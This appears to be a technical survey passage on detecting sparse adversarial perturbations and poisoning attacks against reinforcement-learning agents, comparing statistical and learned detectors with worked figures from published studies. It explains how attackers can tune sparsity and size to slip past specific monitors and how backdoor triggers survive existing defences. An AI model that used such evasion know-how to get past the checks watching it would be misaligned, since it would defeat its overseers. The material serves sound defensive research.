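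An alarm on single frames needs a stricter threshold than one on the episode mean, because it can raise a false alarm on any of an episode's 535 frames. If the scores are normally distributed and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of clean episodes, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations for the episode mean and 4.12 for single frames. The table shows the detection power per episode at these thresholds.

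| Attack | Episode mean | Single frames |
|---|---|---|
| 6 frames, s = 5 | 15% | over 99% |
| 6 frames, s = 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 535 frames, s = 0.5 | over 99% | 8% |

Attacking rarely therefore helps an attacker evade a detector that uses the episode mean, but only a small s helps against an alarm on single frames. An attacker who acts on fewer steps may need to make a larger change at each one to do the same damage. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) reports this effect in energy forecasting. Attacking 40% of the time steps did nearly as much harm as attacking all of them, and the detector missed only 1.0% of these sparse attacks, compared with 1.9% of the full attacks. The detector compares forecasts from different subsets of the same data. The sparse attack concentrated the perturbation in fewer steps, so leaving some of those steps out changed the forecasts more.

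Real game frames are not independent, because each closely resembles the one before. If the scores of neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance, the mean of 535 frames is only about as precise as the mean of 28 independent ones. The six attacked frames then move the mean by 0.06s standard deviations instead of 0.26s.

Correlation can also help the defender. A detector that predicts each score from the previous one makes errors with a standard deviation of only 0.44, so a sudden rise of s puts the score 2.3s standard deviations above the prediction. If the score stays high, each later frame is only about 0.23s standard deviations above its prediction, because the prediction has risen too.

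Averaging over short windows works best when the attacked frames are close together. If all six fall within one window of 20 frames, the mean of that window moves by 1.3s standard deviations, again assuming independence. If they fall in six different windows, each mean moves by only 0.22s. A defender can run detectors with several window lengths at once, but each then needs a stricter threshold.

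Waiting for more data also delays the alarm. An episode mean can't be computed until the episode ends. If one wrong action is enough to cause a crash, even an alarm on single frames has to stop that action within the same step.

### Sparse changes to training data

An attacker who can alter the training data doesn't need access to the agent's observations while the agent runs. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards. The attacker changes only the rewards, and tries to make the agent learn a particular policy while changing them as little as possible.

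When Ma and colleagues measured that cost with the L1 norm, the best attacks were sparse. The attack changed 12 of 124 rewards in one grid world, by a total of 1.05, and 10 of 400 in a simulated vehicle task, by a total of 5.44. The grid-world problem has only linear constraints, so at least one of its best L1 solutions is at a corner, where many of the changes are exactly zero.

Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse attacks can be harder to detect, but they did not test this, and their examples show why it need not be true. In a second grid world, the attack raised a single reward from 0 to 3.27. No genuine reward was higher than 2, so a simple range check would find the change. In the vehicle task, the sparse attack changed ten rewards by 0.54 on average, whereas the L2 version's changes had a root-mean-square size of about 0.04 across all 400. The clean rewards in that task follow an exact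 formula, and 390 of them still fit it after the sparse attack, so a defender could fit the formula to the majority and look for exceptions, although noisy rewards would make this harder.

Cui, Han and colleagues (*BadRL*, 2024) studied backdoors, in which poisoned training makes a policy misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears in its observation. They poisoned 0.002% to 0.003% of the training steps in four Atari games. The policies kept 94% to 100% of their normal performance without the trigger, but performance fell by 76% to 100% when the trigger appeared in 0.5% to 4.9% of observations.

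Two existing defences failed against these backdoors. One did not locate the trigger, and the other, which filters observations, did not stop the trigger from working. Cui and colleagues attribute both failures mainly to the trigger's design, so the tests don't show that the defences failed because few steps were poisoned.

A defender screening a dataset, unlike one monitoring a running agent, can compare every entry with all the others, including later ones, and retrain without the suspicious entries to see whether the policy changes. False alarms also matter less. At a poisoning rate of 0.003%, a million training steps contain 30 poisoned ones. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 clean steps along with any poisoned ones it caught, but discarding 1% of the data may do little harm.

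An operator who has recorded the agent's normal behaviour can monitor it against a trusted reference. But someone screening a dataset may have to learn what is normal from data that the attacker has already altered, and a poisoned entry they miss can affect every later run of the policy. If the agent learns while it acts, as Cui and colleagues' victim agents did, the defender may also have no finished dataset to screen before the policy starts to change.

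## When does a statistical detector miss a sparse change?

A detector that adds up residuals over thousands of inputs can miss a large change to one of them, because random variation in the others hides it. A detector that uses only the largest residual catches that change easily, but it can miss a small shift in every input. A defender can cover both cases with little downside by running the two detectors together.

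### The energy and maximum statistics

Suppose a detector turns each of an observation's d inputs into a residual. As a simple model of clean data, treat the residuals r₁ to r_d as independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack that moves an input by some amount shifts its residual by that amount divided by the input's normal spread. The two statistics are

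> energy = r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d²
>
> maximum = the largest of |r₁|, |r₂|, …, |r_d|

The square of a clean residual is 1 on average, so the energy of d residuals averages d. Its standard deviation is √(2d). For an Atari observation with 28,224 inputs, the average is 28,224 and the standard deviation is about 238. A false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at 28,616. If an attacker shifts one residual by 10, which is 10 standard deviations for that input, the energy rises by 100 on average. This is only 0.42 standard deviations of the energy, so the detector catches the change only 11% of the time.

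The threshold for the maximum statistic must also account for the number of inputs, since a few of 28,224 clean residuals will be fairly large by chance. To keep the share of clean observations with a residual beyond the threshold at 5%, each residual must have only about a 1.8 in a million chance of exceeding it. The resulting threshold is 4.77, and a residual shifted by 10 almost always exceeds it.

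The results reverse when the attacker shifts every residual by 0.2. The energy rises by 1,129 on average, or 4.8 standard deviations, so the energy statistic almost always catches the attack. But no single residual looks unusual, so the maximum statistic catches only 7% of these attacks, barely more than its false-alarm rate.

The table gives the same two calculations for a robot with 17 inputs. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the thresholds are 27.6 for the energy and 2.97 for the maximum.

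| Change | Energy, 28,224 inputs | Maximum, 28,224 inputs | Energy, 17 inputs | Maximum, 17 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One residual shifted by 10 | 11% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Every residual shifted by 0.2 | over 99% | 7% | 7% | 6% |

With only 17 inputs, the energy detector catches the large change to one input. A single residual must shift by 19.8 in the Atari observation to have a 50% chance of setting off this detector, but by only 3.4 in the robot's. The maximum detector requires shifts of 4.7 and 2.9 for the same chance. A sparse attacker can therefore exploit the energy statistic's weakness with shifts from 4.7 to 19.8 in the Atari case, but only from 2.9 to 3.4 in the robot's. Both detectors miss the shift of 0.2 on the robot because 17 shifts of that size add up to very little.

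A false-alarm rate of 5% per observation would be far too high for most controllers. At one false alarm in 10,000 observations, the shift needed for a 50% chance of detection in the Atari case rises to 29.9 for the energy statistic and 5.9 for the maximum, so a stricter threshold widens the gap between the two.

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) gives the general rule. With d inputs, the smallest shift in a single residual that can be detected reliably grows roughly as d^(1/4) for the energy statistic, but only as √(2 log d) for the maximum. Increasing d from ten thousand to a hundred million multiplies the first threshold by ten but raises the second only from 4.3 to 6.1.

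Each statistic is also the best choice for a particular kind of change. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the energy statistic has the highest guaranteed power against changes whose squared shifts sum to at least a given amount. For very large d, the maximum has the highest guaranteed power against changes that shift at least one residual by a given amount.

### What the comparison holds equal

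The two Atari attacks above differ in size as well as in sparsity. The sparse one has an L2 norm of 10 in residual units and the dense one 33.6, so the dense attack adds about 11 times as much energy. If the dense attack also had an L2 norm of 10, it would shift each residual by only 0.06 and would be harder to detect than the sparse one. The energy statistic would catch 11% of either attack, but the maximum would catch almost all of the sparse attacks and only about 5% of the dense ones.

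The next table compares a change to one input with an even change to all d inputs, both measured in residual units.

| Quantity held equal | Energy added by the one-input change, relative to the even change |
|---|---|
| Largest single change (L-infinity) | 1/d as much |
| L2 norm | the same |
| Total change (L1) | d times as much |
| Effect on a linear objective | depends on the gradient |

In the first row, each altered sensor moves by the same amount, and a sparser attack alters fewer of them. This comparison may be behind the claim that sparse changes are stealthier, but it doesn't account for how much harm the attacks do. The third row corresponds to the matching rule under which Huang and colleagues found L1 attacks the most damaging. That rule lets the attacker concentrate a large change on a few pixels, which also makes the energy of the change much larger if the inputs have similar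 spreads.

The last row is the most useful for an attacker who needs a certain amount of damage. Let g be the gradient in residual units and G the gain the attacker needs. In the linear model, the attacker can change only the most sensitive input, change every input in proportion to its sensitivity (the L2-optimal attack), or change every input by the same amount. These add the following energies:

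> one input: G² / ‖g‖∞²
>
> L2-optimal: G² / ‖g‖₂²
>
> equal steps: dG² / ‖g‖₁²

The one-input change never adds less energy than the L2-optimal one, because the largest entry of g can't exceed the L2 norm of g. It adds less than the equal-step change only if ‖g‖₁ is below √d × ‖g‖∞, so the most sensitive input must be more than √d times as sensitive as the average one. The factor √d is 4.1 for 17 inputs and 168 for an Atari observation.

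For the earlier gradient g = (3, 1, 0.5, 0.1), the most sensitive input is 2.6 times as sensitive as the average. This is more than √d = 2, so the condition holds. The table shows the three changes that each gain 1.

| Change | Energy added | Largest change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| L2-optimal | 0.097 | 0.292 | 0.448 |
| Equal steps | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.870 |

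For the same effect on the policy, the one-input change has the smallest total change, the L2-optimal change adds the least energy, and the equal-step change has the lowest peak. This holds for any gradient, apart from ties. The one-input change is therefore never the hardest to detect by energy or by peak, unless the policy reacts to only one input. An attacker might still choose it if only one sensor is within reach.

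The extra energy a sparse change adds depends on how many inputs affect the policy. If a policy reacts equally to 50 pixels and ignores the rest, changing one of those pixels adds 50 times as much energy as spreading the same effect over all 50. Producing that effect by changing all 28,224 pixels equally adds even more energy, because most of the change falls on pixels the policy ignores.

These results assume a linear objective. Shirian and colleagues tested capped attacks on image classifiers and found that a real attack can sometimes have a much lower peak and still succeed almost as often, which would make it harder to detect with the maximum statistic.

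### A moderate change to a few dozen inputs

Both statistics can do poorly when an attack alters a few dozen inputs by a moderate amount. Suppose an attacker shifts 60 of the 28,224 residuals by 2.5 each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the energy statistic catches 47% of these attacks and the maximum catches 53%.

Counting the large residuals works better. A clean observation contains 1.8 residuals beyond ±4 on average, and this attack adds about four more. A detector that raises an alarm at five or more would catch about 69% of the attacks and falsely flag 3.6% of clean observations. However, the ±4 cut-off suits this attack, and a defender doesn't know in advance how many inputs an attacker will alter or by how much.

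Higher criticism solves this problem by trying many cut-offs. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) developed it from a story in the statistician John Tukey's 1976 class notes. A psychologist runs 250 significance tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance. Tukey proposed counting how many standard deviations the number of significant results is above the number expected by chance, and treating a value of 2 or more as evidence of a real effect. The psychologist would have needed at least 20 significant results to reach that value.

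Donoho and Jin take the largest such excess over a range of significance levels. In the two-sided form that Arias-Castro and colleagues use, the statistic is

> HC = the largest value, over all cut-offs t, of (N(t) − d·p(t)) / √(d·p(t)(1 − p(t)))

where N(t) is the number of residuals beyond ±t and p(t) is the chance that a clean residual falls beyond ±t. In the example with 60 altered inputs, the average number beyond ±4 rises from 1.8 to 5.8 and the denominator is 1.34, so the term for t = 4 is about 3. Searching over many cut-offs also raises the score of clean data, so higher criticism needs a higher threshold than a count with a single cut-off chosen in advance.

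Donoho and Jin found that the best cut-off for weak changes is twice the size of the shift. Few altered residuals are that large, but clean ones become rare even faster as the cut-off rises, so the altered ones stand out more.

### The detection boundary

Some changes are so small and so sparse that no detector can find them. To describe the limit, Donoho and Jin let the number of altered inputs be d^(1−β) and the shift in each be √(2r log d). A larger β means a sparser change and a larger r means a stronger one. Building on earlier work by Ingster, they give the smallest detectable r as

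> r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
>
> r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

This curve is the detection boundary. If a change falls below it, every test becomes no better than guessing as d grows, even a test designed for that exact kind of change. Higher criticism almost always detects a change above the curve when d is large, and it doesn't require β or r as inputs. The boundary for the maximum statistic follows the second formula for all β above 1/2, so this test needs a stronger change than higher criticism does when β is below 3/4. The table shows the shifts these formulas give for an Atari observation.

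| Altered inputs (approximate) | β | Shift at the detection boundary | Shift needed by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| 13 | 0.75 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.10 | 3.10 |

These figures describe the limit of very large d, and 28,224 inputs are too few for them to be accurate. In the example above, the test based on the maximum caught only 53% of attacks that shifted 60 residuals by 2.5, even though that shift is well above the 1.66 in the table. Convergence to the limit can be slow. In Donoho and Jin's calculations for one weak change above the boundary, the expected excess at the best cut-off was only 2.29 with ten billion inputs, still below the threshold of about 2.50.

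The theory is more useful for choosing a test. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the energy statistic is close to optimal when an attack alters more than about √d of an observation's d inputs, which is 168 for Atari. The maximum is optimal when the attack alters fewer than about d^(1/4) inputs, or 13 for Atari. Between those two thresholds, higher criticism does better than both.

Their simulations with 10,000 and 100,000 variables agree with this pattern. For each test, they measured the lowest achievable sum of the false-alarm and missed-detection rates. As more variables were altered, the energy statistic improved quickly and the maximum got worse. The energy statistic beat the maximum when √d of the d variables had changed. Higher criticism remained competitive throughout.

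A single clean residual that happens to be very large can also dominate the higher criticism score, so a low false-alarm rate requires a very high threshold. Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring cut-offs beyond which fewer than one clean residual is expected. This works well in samples of moderate size but discards most of the evidence from a single enormous change, so a defender who uses this version should also keep the maximum statistic.

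### Running two tests together

A defender who doesn't know how sparse an attack will be can run the energy and maximum detectors side by side, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and respond when either raises an alarm. The combined false-alarm rate is then at most 5%. In the Atari example, the pair catches over 99% of both attacks in the first table. A shift in one residual has a 50% chance of detection at 4.8, only slightly above the 4.7 needed with the maximum detector alone.

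*Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) proves that, for large d, a test that sums the squares may detect a sparse change barely more often than it raises a false alarm. A test that uses the maximum has the same problem with a dense change. A test that combines the two can detect both kinds of change.

The two scores become nearly independent in clean data as d grows, which makes it easier to set a combined threshold. *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables* (2022) uses this result to combine the two p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. Each p-value is the chance that clean data would produce a score at least as extreme as the one observed.

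*Spatial-Sign based Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2024) combines them differently and compares that combination with a simple pair of tests like the one above. Such a pair is at least as powerful as the better of its two tests run alone at half the total false-alarm rate. The pair can be considerably more powerful than that when each test has a moderate chance of detecting the attack.

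### When residuals are not normal

The thresholds above assume that residuals have the thin tails of a normal distribution, but real sensors often produce extreme readings more frequently. If the residuals instead followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, about 46 of the 28,224 clean residuals in each observation would exceed 4.77, and the maximum detector would raise false alarms constantly. The defender should instead set the threshold from recordings of normal operation. This would raise the threshold and allow larger sparse changes to go undetected.

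*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes a maximum test for heavy-tailed data. The test uses only the direction of each observation vector from the centre, so a few extreme observations can't dominate the result. It needs many observations, and the smallest shift it can detect is proportional to √(log d / n), where d is the dimension and n is the number of observations. As with the episode mean, extra observations help little if the attacker acts only once.

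Game images fit the normal model even less well. Suppose a pixel in Pong is white (1) when the ball covers it, which happens in one frame out of a thousand, and black (0) otherwise. The pixel's average is 0.001 and its standard deviation is 0.032, so its residual is almost 32 whenever the real ball passes over it. A maximum detector with a threshold high enough to allow the real ball would also allow a false one. The false image is abnormal because it contains two balls, but a rule that scores each pixel separately cannot detect that. A defender could add a check for a second ball or use a detector that learns which combinations of pixels occur.

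### Noisy sensors and correlated sensors

Dividing by the normal spread lets an attacker make larger changes to a noisy sensor's reading without being detected. Suppose a heating controller reads one thermometer on an inside wall, with a normal spread of 0.5 degrees, and another beside an outside door, with a spread of 2 degrees. Raising the wall reading by 3 degrees shifts its residual by 6 and adds 36 to the energy. Raising the door reading by the same amount shifts its residual by only 1.5 and adds 2.25.

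A policy trained with both thermometers may have learned to rely less on the noisy one by the door, so that sensor is not necessarily the better target.

The normal spread can also depend on the time or the situation. Sunlight varies widely during the day but is zero at night. A detector that uses one spread for all 24 hours would accept a false reading of weak sunlight at midnight, but one with a separate spread for each hour would reject it.

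The energy statistic treats sensors as independent, although readings from nearby sensors usually rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance, D, takes this into account. If r is the vector of residuals and C is the matrix of correlations between them in clean data, then

> D² = rᵀC⁻¹r

If there are no correlations, D² is the same as the energy. For two sensors with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

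> D² = (r₁² − 2ρr₁r₂ + r₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose two thermometers in the same room have residuals with a correlation of 0.95. If one residual is 2 and the other is 0, D² is 4 / 0.0975 ≈ 41. If both are 2, D² is only 4.1. In clean data, D² for two sensors exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time, so the first pair is highly abnormal and the second is not. The energy statistic ranks them the other way round, at 4 and 8, because it doesn't account for the disagreement between the thermometers, which is the best evidence that someone has altered one of them.

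*Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (Hall and Jin, 2010) shows that this advantage is general. For a given sparsity and strength of change, independent noise is the hardest case for a detector that knows the correlations. Such a detector can whiten correlated residuals, transforming them into independent ones with a standard deviation of 1. Whitening removes the variation that the sensors share but keeps most of a change to only one of them. In the thermometer example, predicting one reading from the other leaves a typical error of only √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31 normal spreads, so a shift in one thermometer alone stands out 3.2 times as much.

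Ordinary higher criticism does not benefit from correlations between the residuals, because it uses only their sizes. Hall and Jin point out that shuffling the inputs would not change its score, even though shuffling destroys the correlation pattern. Their version uses the correlations before counting the large values.

The correlations are harder to use when the observation is large. An Atari observation has about 398 million pairs of inputs, and the defender can't invert a correlation matrix estimated directly from recordings unless there are more recorded observations than inputs. A defender can simplify the estimate by comparing each pixel only with its neighbours, or by assuming that correlation depends only on the distance between pixels. Pixels that never change have a spread of zero, so they need a separate check.

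Correlation also gives little protection when the attacker controls the whole group. An attacker who has broken into a data link shared by both thermometers can shift their readings together, and D² then rises less than the energy does. The defender would need to compare these readings with an independent one from a sensor on a different link.

### The building-energy study

Few studies of attacks on policies test whether statistical checks would detect the attacks. *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), a master's thesis, does so for an agent that charges and discharges a building's battery. The agent runs in CityLearn, a simulator based largely on recorded measurements, which makes the test more realistic than one on artificial data. Each episode lasts a year, and every hour the agent receives 31 inputs, including the time, the weather, forecasts, electricity prices and the battery's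 charge.

The attack that Broda-Milian calls stealthy was dense. It could alter 24 of the 31 inputs, all except the six time inputs and the reading of solar generation. It could change most of the 24 by up to 3% of their range, such as 0.8 °C for outdoor temperature. Broda-Milian chose this limit because it was close to the normal variation from one hour to the next. The attacker had full access to a policy trained with SAC and tried to reverse its decisions to charge or discharge. The attack increased the building's power consumption by nearly 10%.

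Broda-Milian used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to check whether the altered observations were plausible. This test checks whether two sets of observations could come from the same distribution by comparing the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between them. It measured similarity with a Gaussian kernel, which depends on squared differences summed over all inputs. Like the energy statistic, it can therefore miss a change to one input amid normal variation in the others, although this weakness should be much smaller with only 31 inputs than with images.

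Finding a suitable baseline was difficult. When Broda-Milian split the clean year by months, weeks, days, or odd and even hours, the test often classified the two parts as different distributions, because weather and electricity use follow seasons and routines. Broda-Milian solved this by randomly assigning 12 hours of each day to each half, and repeated the split 100 times to get a range of normal results.

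The test did not detect the stealthy attack, which had a budget of 3% (p = 0.39). It did detect an attack with a budget of 5% (p = 0.005), although that attack also left the time inputs unchanged. Leaving the battery's charge out of the test of another attack, on a PPO policy, raised the p-value from 0 to 1. Evidently, one heavily altered input had been enough to expose the whole set of observations.

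Broda-Milian describes the test as an ideal case for the defender because it compares the attacked observations with the true ones from the same year, but this may have made the attack look more normal than it was. The two sets share the same weather hour by hour, so they are more alike than two independent samples would be. Some attacks had p-values of 1.0, as one would expect if the sets were unusually similar. A defender with the true readings could subtract them to find the changes, while one without them would have to compare different years, whose normal differences might hide the attack.

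Broda-Milian detected the same attack by applying the test to changes from one hour to the next, with a p-value of 0. The attack computed each perturbation without regard to the one before, which made the readings fluctuate more. The average hourly change was 49% larger than normal for outdoor temperature and 50% larger for net electricity consumption, but only 7% larger for the battery's charge. The attack also produced false sunlight readings at night, which a rule based on the time of day would catch without any statistics.

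A defender can also compare forecasts with later readings, since CityLearn's observations include predictions of temperature, humidity, sunlight and price 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. An attacker who raises a forecast and then lowers the corresponding reading can make them disagree by up to twice the budget. In the experiment, the average error in the temperature forecasts grew by 0.75 °C, and the largest increase was 1.6 °C.

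These inconsistencies were clear over a whole year but much harder to see in any one hour. Broda-Milian found that 97.6% of the hourly changes under attack stayed within the range seen in clean data. An attacker who wanted to cause a single spike in power demand might need to falsify only a few hours of data, so the defender would have to detect the attack from those hours alone.

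## How well do learned detectors find small, sparse changes?

Changing only a few inputs can help an attacker get past a learned detector that averages over every input, such as an autoencoder. Changing few inputs should help much less against a detector that measures how far the policy's hidden features have moved, and not at all against one that uses only the actions. These expectations come mainly from how the detectors work. There is little direct evidence about sparse attacks, because the main tests on policies used dense attacks or simulated faults.

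Engineers train all these detectors on recordings of clean episodes. The detectors differ in what they compare with those recordings.

| Detector | What it scores | Effect of altering only a few inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the observation | Normal errors on the other inputs can hide the change |
| Hidden features | Distance of the policy's internal features from their usual values | Little, since the features must move for the action to change |
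| Next-observation prediction | Difference between the predicted and actual observation | Same as for the autoencoder, unless the detector compares actions |
| Action pattern | How often each action follows each other action | None |

### Averaging the reconstruction error

An autoencoder trained on clean observations should reconstruct similar observations accurately and abnormal ones poorly. The anomaly score is usually the squared reconstruction error, averaged or summed over all the inputs. Like the energy statistic, this score can miss a large error on a single input.

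Suppose the detector checks one 84 by 84 image, and its autoencoder's average squared error on clean images is 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.0001. An attacker turns one black pixel white, and the autoencoder rebuilds it as black. The squared error on that pixel is 1, which raises the average over 7,056 pixels by 0.00014, or 1.4 standard deviations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector catches this change only 18% of the time. With four such pixels, the average rises by 5.7 standard deviations, and the detector almost always catches the change.

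Averaging the error over all pixels weakens the evidence of a sparse change, but dense changes can be even harder to detect this way. If the attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 and the autoencoder removes the perturbation, the average error rises by only about 0.0001, and the power is 9%. A change of 0.001 per pixel, which often halved scores in Huang and colleagues' experiments, would raise the average error by a hundredth as much and be practically undetectable.

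The example depends on the autoencoder failing to reproduce the altered pixel. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a flexible autoencoder can sometimes reproduce abnormal inputs accurately, which leaves little error to detect.

An autoencoder can leave out small objects, such as the ball in Pong, and still have a low average error because they cover so few pixels. If it leaves out the ball, every clean image has a large error where the ball is, so the largest error is no better than the maximum statistic at detecting a false ball.

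### Distance in the policy's hidden features

As noted earlier, a perturbation can't change the action without changing the policy's hidden features. In a typical policy network, the score for each action is a weighted sum of the features in the last hidden layer, which makes it possible to calculate how far they must move:

> score of action c = w_c · f + b_c

Here f is the vector of features, and w_c and b_c are the weights and the constant for action c. Suppose braking leads coasting by a margin m. For coasting to win, the attacker must move the features by at least

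> m / ‖w_coast − w_brake‖₂

With a margin of 0.1 and a weight difference of size 0.5, the features must move by at least 0.2 to change the action, whether the attacker alters one pixel or all of them. But the altered features may still resemble those of a normal situation in which coasting is right.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector on this principle for PPO policies. They recorded the last hidden layer's features during play and reduced them to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They then grouped the recordings by the action the policy chose and calculated each group's mean and covariance. A new observation's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest group. If the features are normally distributed, the threshold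 for a 5% false-alarm rate is 67.5.

Using 50 numbers greatly reduces the dilution. A shift along one direction has a 50% chance of detection at about 4.3 standard deviations, compared with 19.8 for a shift in one residual when the energy statistic covers all 28,224 inputs of an Atari observation.

A second version of the detector uses a robust Mahalanobis distance. It estimates each group's mean and covariance from only the most tightly clustered recordings, so that a few abnormal recordings don't distort the model of normal behaviour.

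Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on six Atari games, using random noise and FGSM attacks, which were dense and in effect had an L-infinity budget. The table gives the accuracy of detectors trained on clean data against the weakest attack and the weakest noise in each game. Half of the test observations were altered, so guessing would give 50%.

| Game | Attack budget | Ordinary | Robust | Noise (standard deviation) | Ordinary | Robust |
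|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.001 | 88.3% | 90.8% | 0.02 | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Asterix | 0.001 | 88.3% | 93.8% | 0.15 | 50.3% | 84.9% |
| Space Invaders | 0.001 | 94.4% | 95.5% | 0.02 | 50.9% | 72.9% |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 99.4% | 95.9% | 0.1 | 50.5% | 86.7% |
| Fishing Derby | 0.001 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.2 | 50.4% | 90.1% |
| Tutankham | 0.001 | 92.5% | 94.7% | 0.04 | 49.9% | 79.8% |

Both versions of the detector found the attacks much more easily than the noise, even though the noise was far larger, with an L2 norm about 20 times that of the attack in Breakout. Random changes mostly cancel out, unlike those an attacker chooses. The detector therefore responds more to a perturbation's effect on the policy than to its size in the image, which is the main reason to expect it to work against sparse attacks too.

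That expectation still needs testing. The FGSM attack was designed to make the policy choose its least likely action, which probably moved the features a long way. A sparse attack that only just switches the agent to its second most likely action might move them much less. The false ball in Huang and colleagues' Pong example could also produce features close to those of a real ball in the same place.

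A feature detector can miss even large differences between images. Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors on unaltered images from a different game. The robust version of the Asterix detector identified Breakout images with 95.0% accuracy, but its accuracy on Space Invaders images was 46.4%, slightly worse than guessing. Almost every part of the Space Invaders screen differed from an Asterix screen, yet the Asterix policy evidently turned those images into features that resembled normal ones.

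The accuracy figures also hide a high false-alarm rate. On Enduro, the robust detector had the same 95.9% accuracy on both attack budgets, on the stronger noise, and on images from two other games. It would get that score if it caught every altered observation and wrongly flagged 8.2% of clean ones. At that rate, it would raise more than one false alarm per second for an Atari agent that makes 15 decisions a second.

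Zhang and colleagues also used the detector while training policies to remove bad data, discarding a whole trajectory if the detector flagged at least half of its states. This rule suits continuous interference, but it would miss an attack on six frames out of 535 even if the detector flagged all six.

### Predicting the next observation

Another kind of detector learns how the environment responds to actions. It predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, then compares the prediction with the actual observation. This can expose an observation that is plausible on its own but doesn't follow from the previous one.

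Evidence of an attack may last only one step. Suppose a descending lander's true heights are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.96, and an attacker adds 0.30 to every height from the second reading onwards. The policy receives 1.00, 1.28 and 1.26. A model that uses the reported height and speed predicts 0.98 for the second reading, an error of 0.30. It then predicts 1.26 for the third, which matches the reported height. A detector that misses the initial jump will find nothing wrong with the later heights unless it compares them with another source, such as a second sensor.

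One such detector is PEDM, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. It uses several networks to predict a range of possible next observations, then scores the actual observation by its squared distance from the closest sampled prediction. This distance includes every input, so a change to one input can be hidden by errors in predicting the others. That should matter little for a simulated lander with eight inputs, but it could matter a great deal when the inputs are thousands of pixels.

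A detector can avoid this dilution by comparing actions instead of pixels. Visual Foresight predicts the current game image from the previous three images and the actions taken, then compares the policy's action values for the predicted and real images. If the prediction is accurate, a single altered pixel that changes the action produces a clear difference in these values.

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) tested Visual Foresight on a DQN policy for Pong. All the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.01. When Visual Foresight detects an attack, it replaces the agent's action with one based on the predicted image, so the scores measure both detection and recovery. Without an attack, the policy scored 21, the maximum.

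| Attack | Perturbation | Score, no defence | Score, Visual Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | New for each observation | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| OSFW | One for the rest of the episode | −20.0 | −19.7 |
| UAP-S | One for all episodes, different for each of the four stacked images | −21.0 | 0.7 |
| UAP-O | One for all episodes, same for each stacked image | −19.8 | 0.4 |
| OSFW(U) | One for all episodes | −21.0 | −21.0 |

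Visual Foresight defeated FGSM completely but did almost nothing against two attacks that reused one perturbation. This is probably because the earlier images also contained the perturbation, which corrupted the prediction. That can't be the full explanation, because UAP-O also adds the same pattern to every image and Visual Foresight partly countered it. Tekgul and Marchal note that the method depends on how accurately it predicts images and on the choice of threshold.

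If corrupted predictions are the problem, a fixed sparse change could also corrupt them. The prediction model would treat a white dot that has been in the same place for several frames as part of the background. A dot that appears in one frame and disappears in the next would be much easier to detect.

### The pattern of actions

Tekgul and Marchal also developed AD3, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector, which ignores observations and relies on the regular pattern that a policy's actions usually follow. In Pong, for example, an agent that has just moved up often keeps moving up, and an attack can make it switch direction more often.

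AD3 first records 12 clean episodes and estimates the probability of each action given the previous one. It then measures how far another 24 clean episodes stray from these probabilities and uses the results to set a threshold. While the agent is running, AD3 keeps estimating the same probabilities for the current episode and computes their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the normal ones. It raises an alarm if the divergence is above the threshold for enough of a set period.

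Suppose that after moving up, an agent normally moves up again 90% of the time and down 10% of the time. If an attack changes these figures to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.31. A one-pixel attack and a dense attack that cause the same actions have the same divergence.

The divergence is much smaller, however, when attacks are infrequent. If the figures change only to 89% and 11%, it is about 0.0005. The shift is a thirtieth as large as before, but the divergence is less than a five-hundredth as large. Qu and colleagues' attack ruined Breakout games by altering one pixel on about 1% of frames, and it would probably change these probabilities too little for AD3 to detect.

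The tests covered three games, three policies per game (DQN, A2C and PPO) and the five attacks in the table above, all with an L-infinity budget of 0.01. Tekgul and Marchal report precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of attacked episodes that AD3 flagged (its detection power per episode).

In Pong, AD3 had perfect precision and recall in all 15 combinations of policy and attack. It also raised the alarm early enough to suspend every attacked DQN game before the agent lost. In Freeway, it was perfect in 12 of 15 combinations, but its recall fell to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 in the other three. Some of these attacks changed only 20% to 30% of the actions in an episode and left the agent's score high, so missing them isn't very serious.

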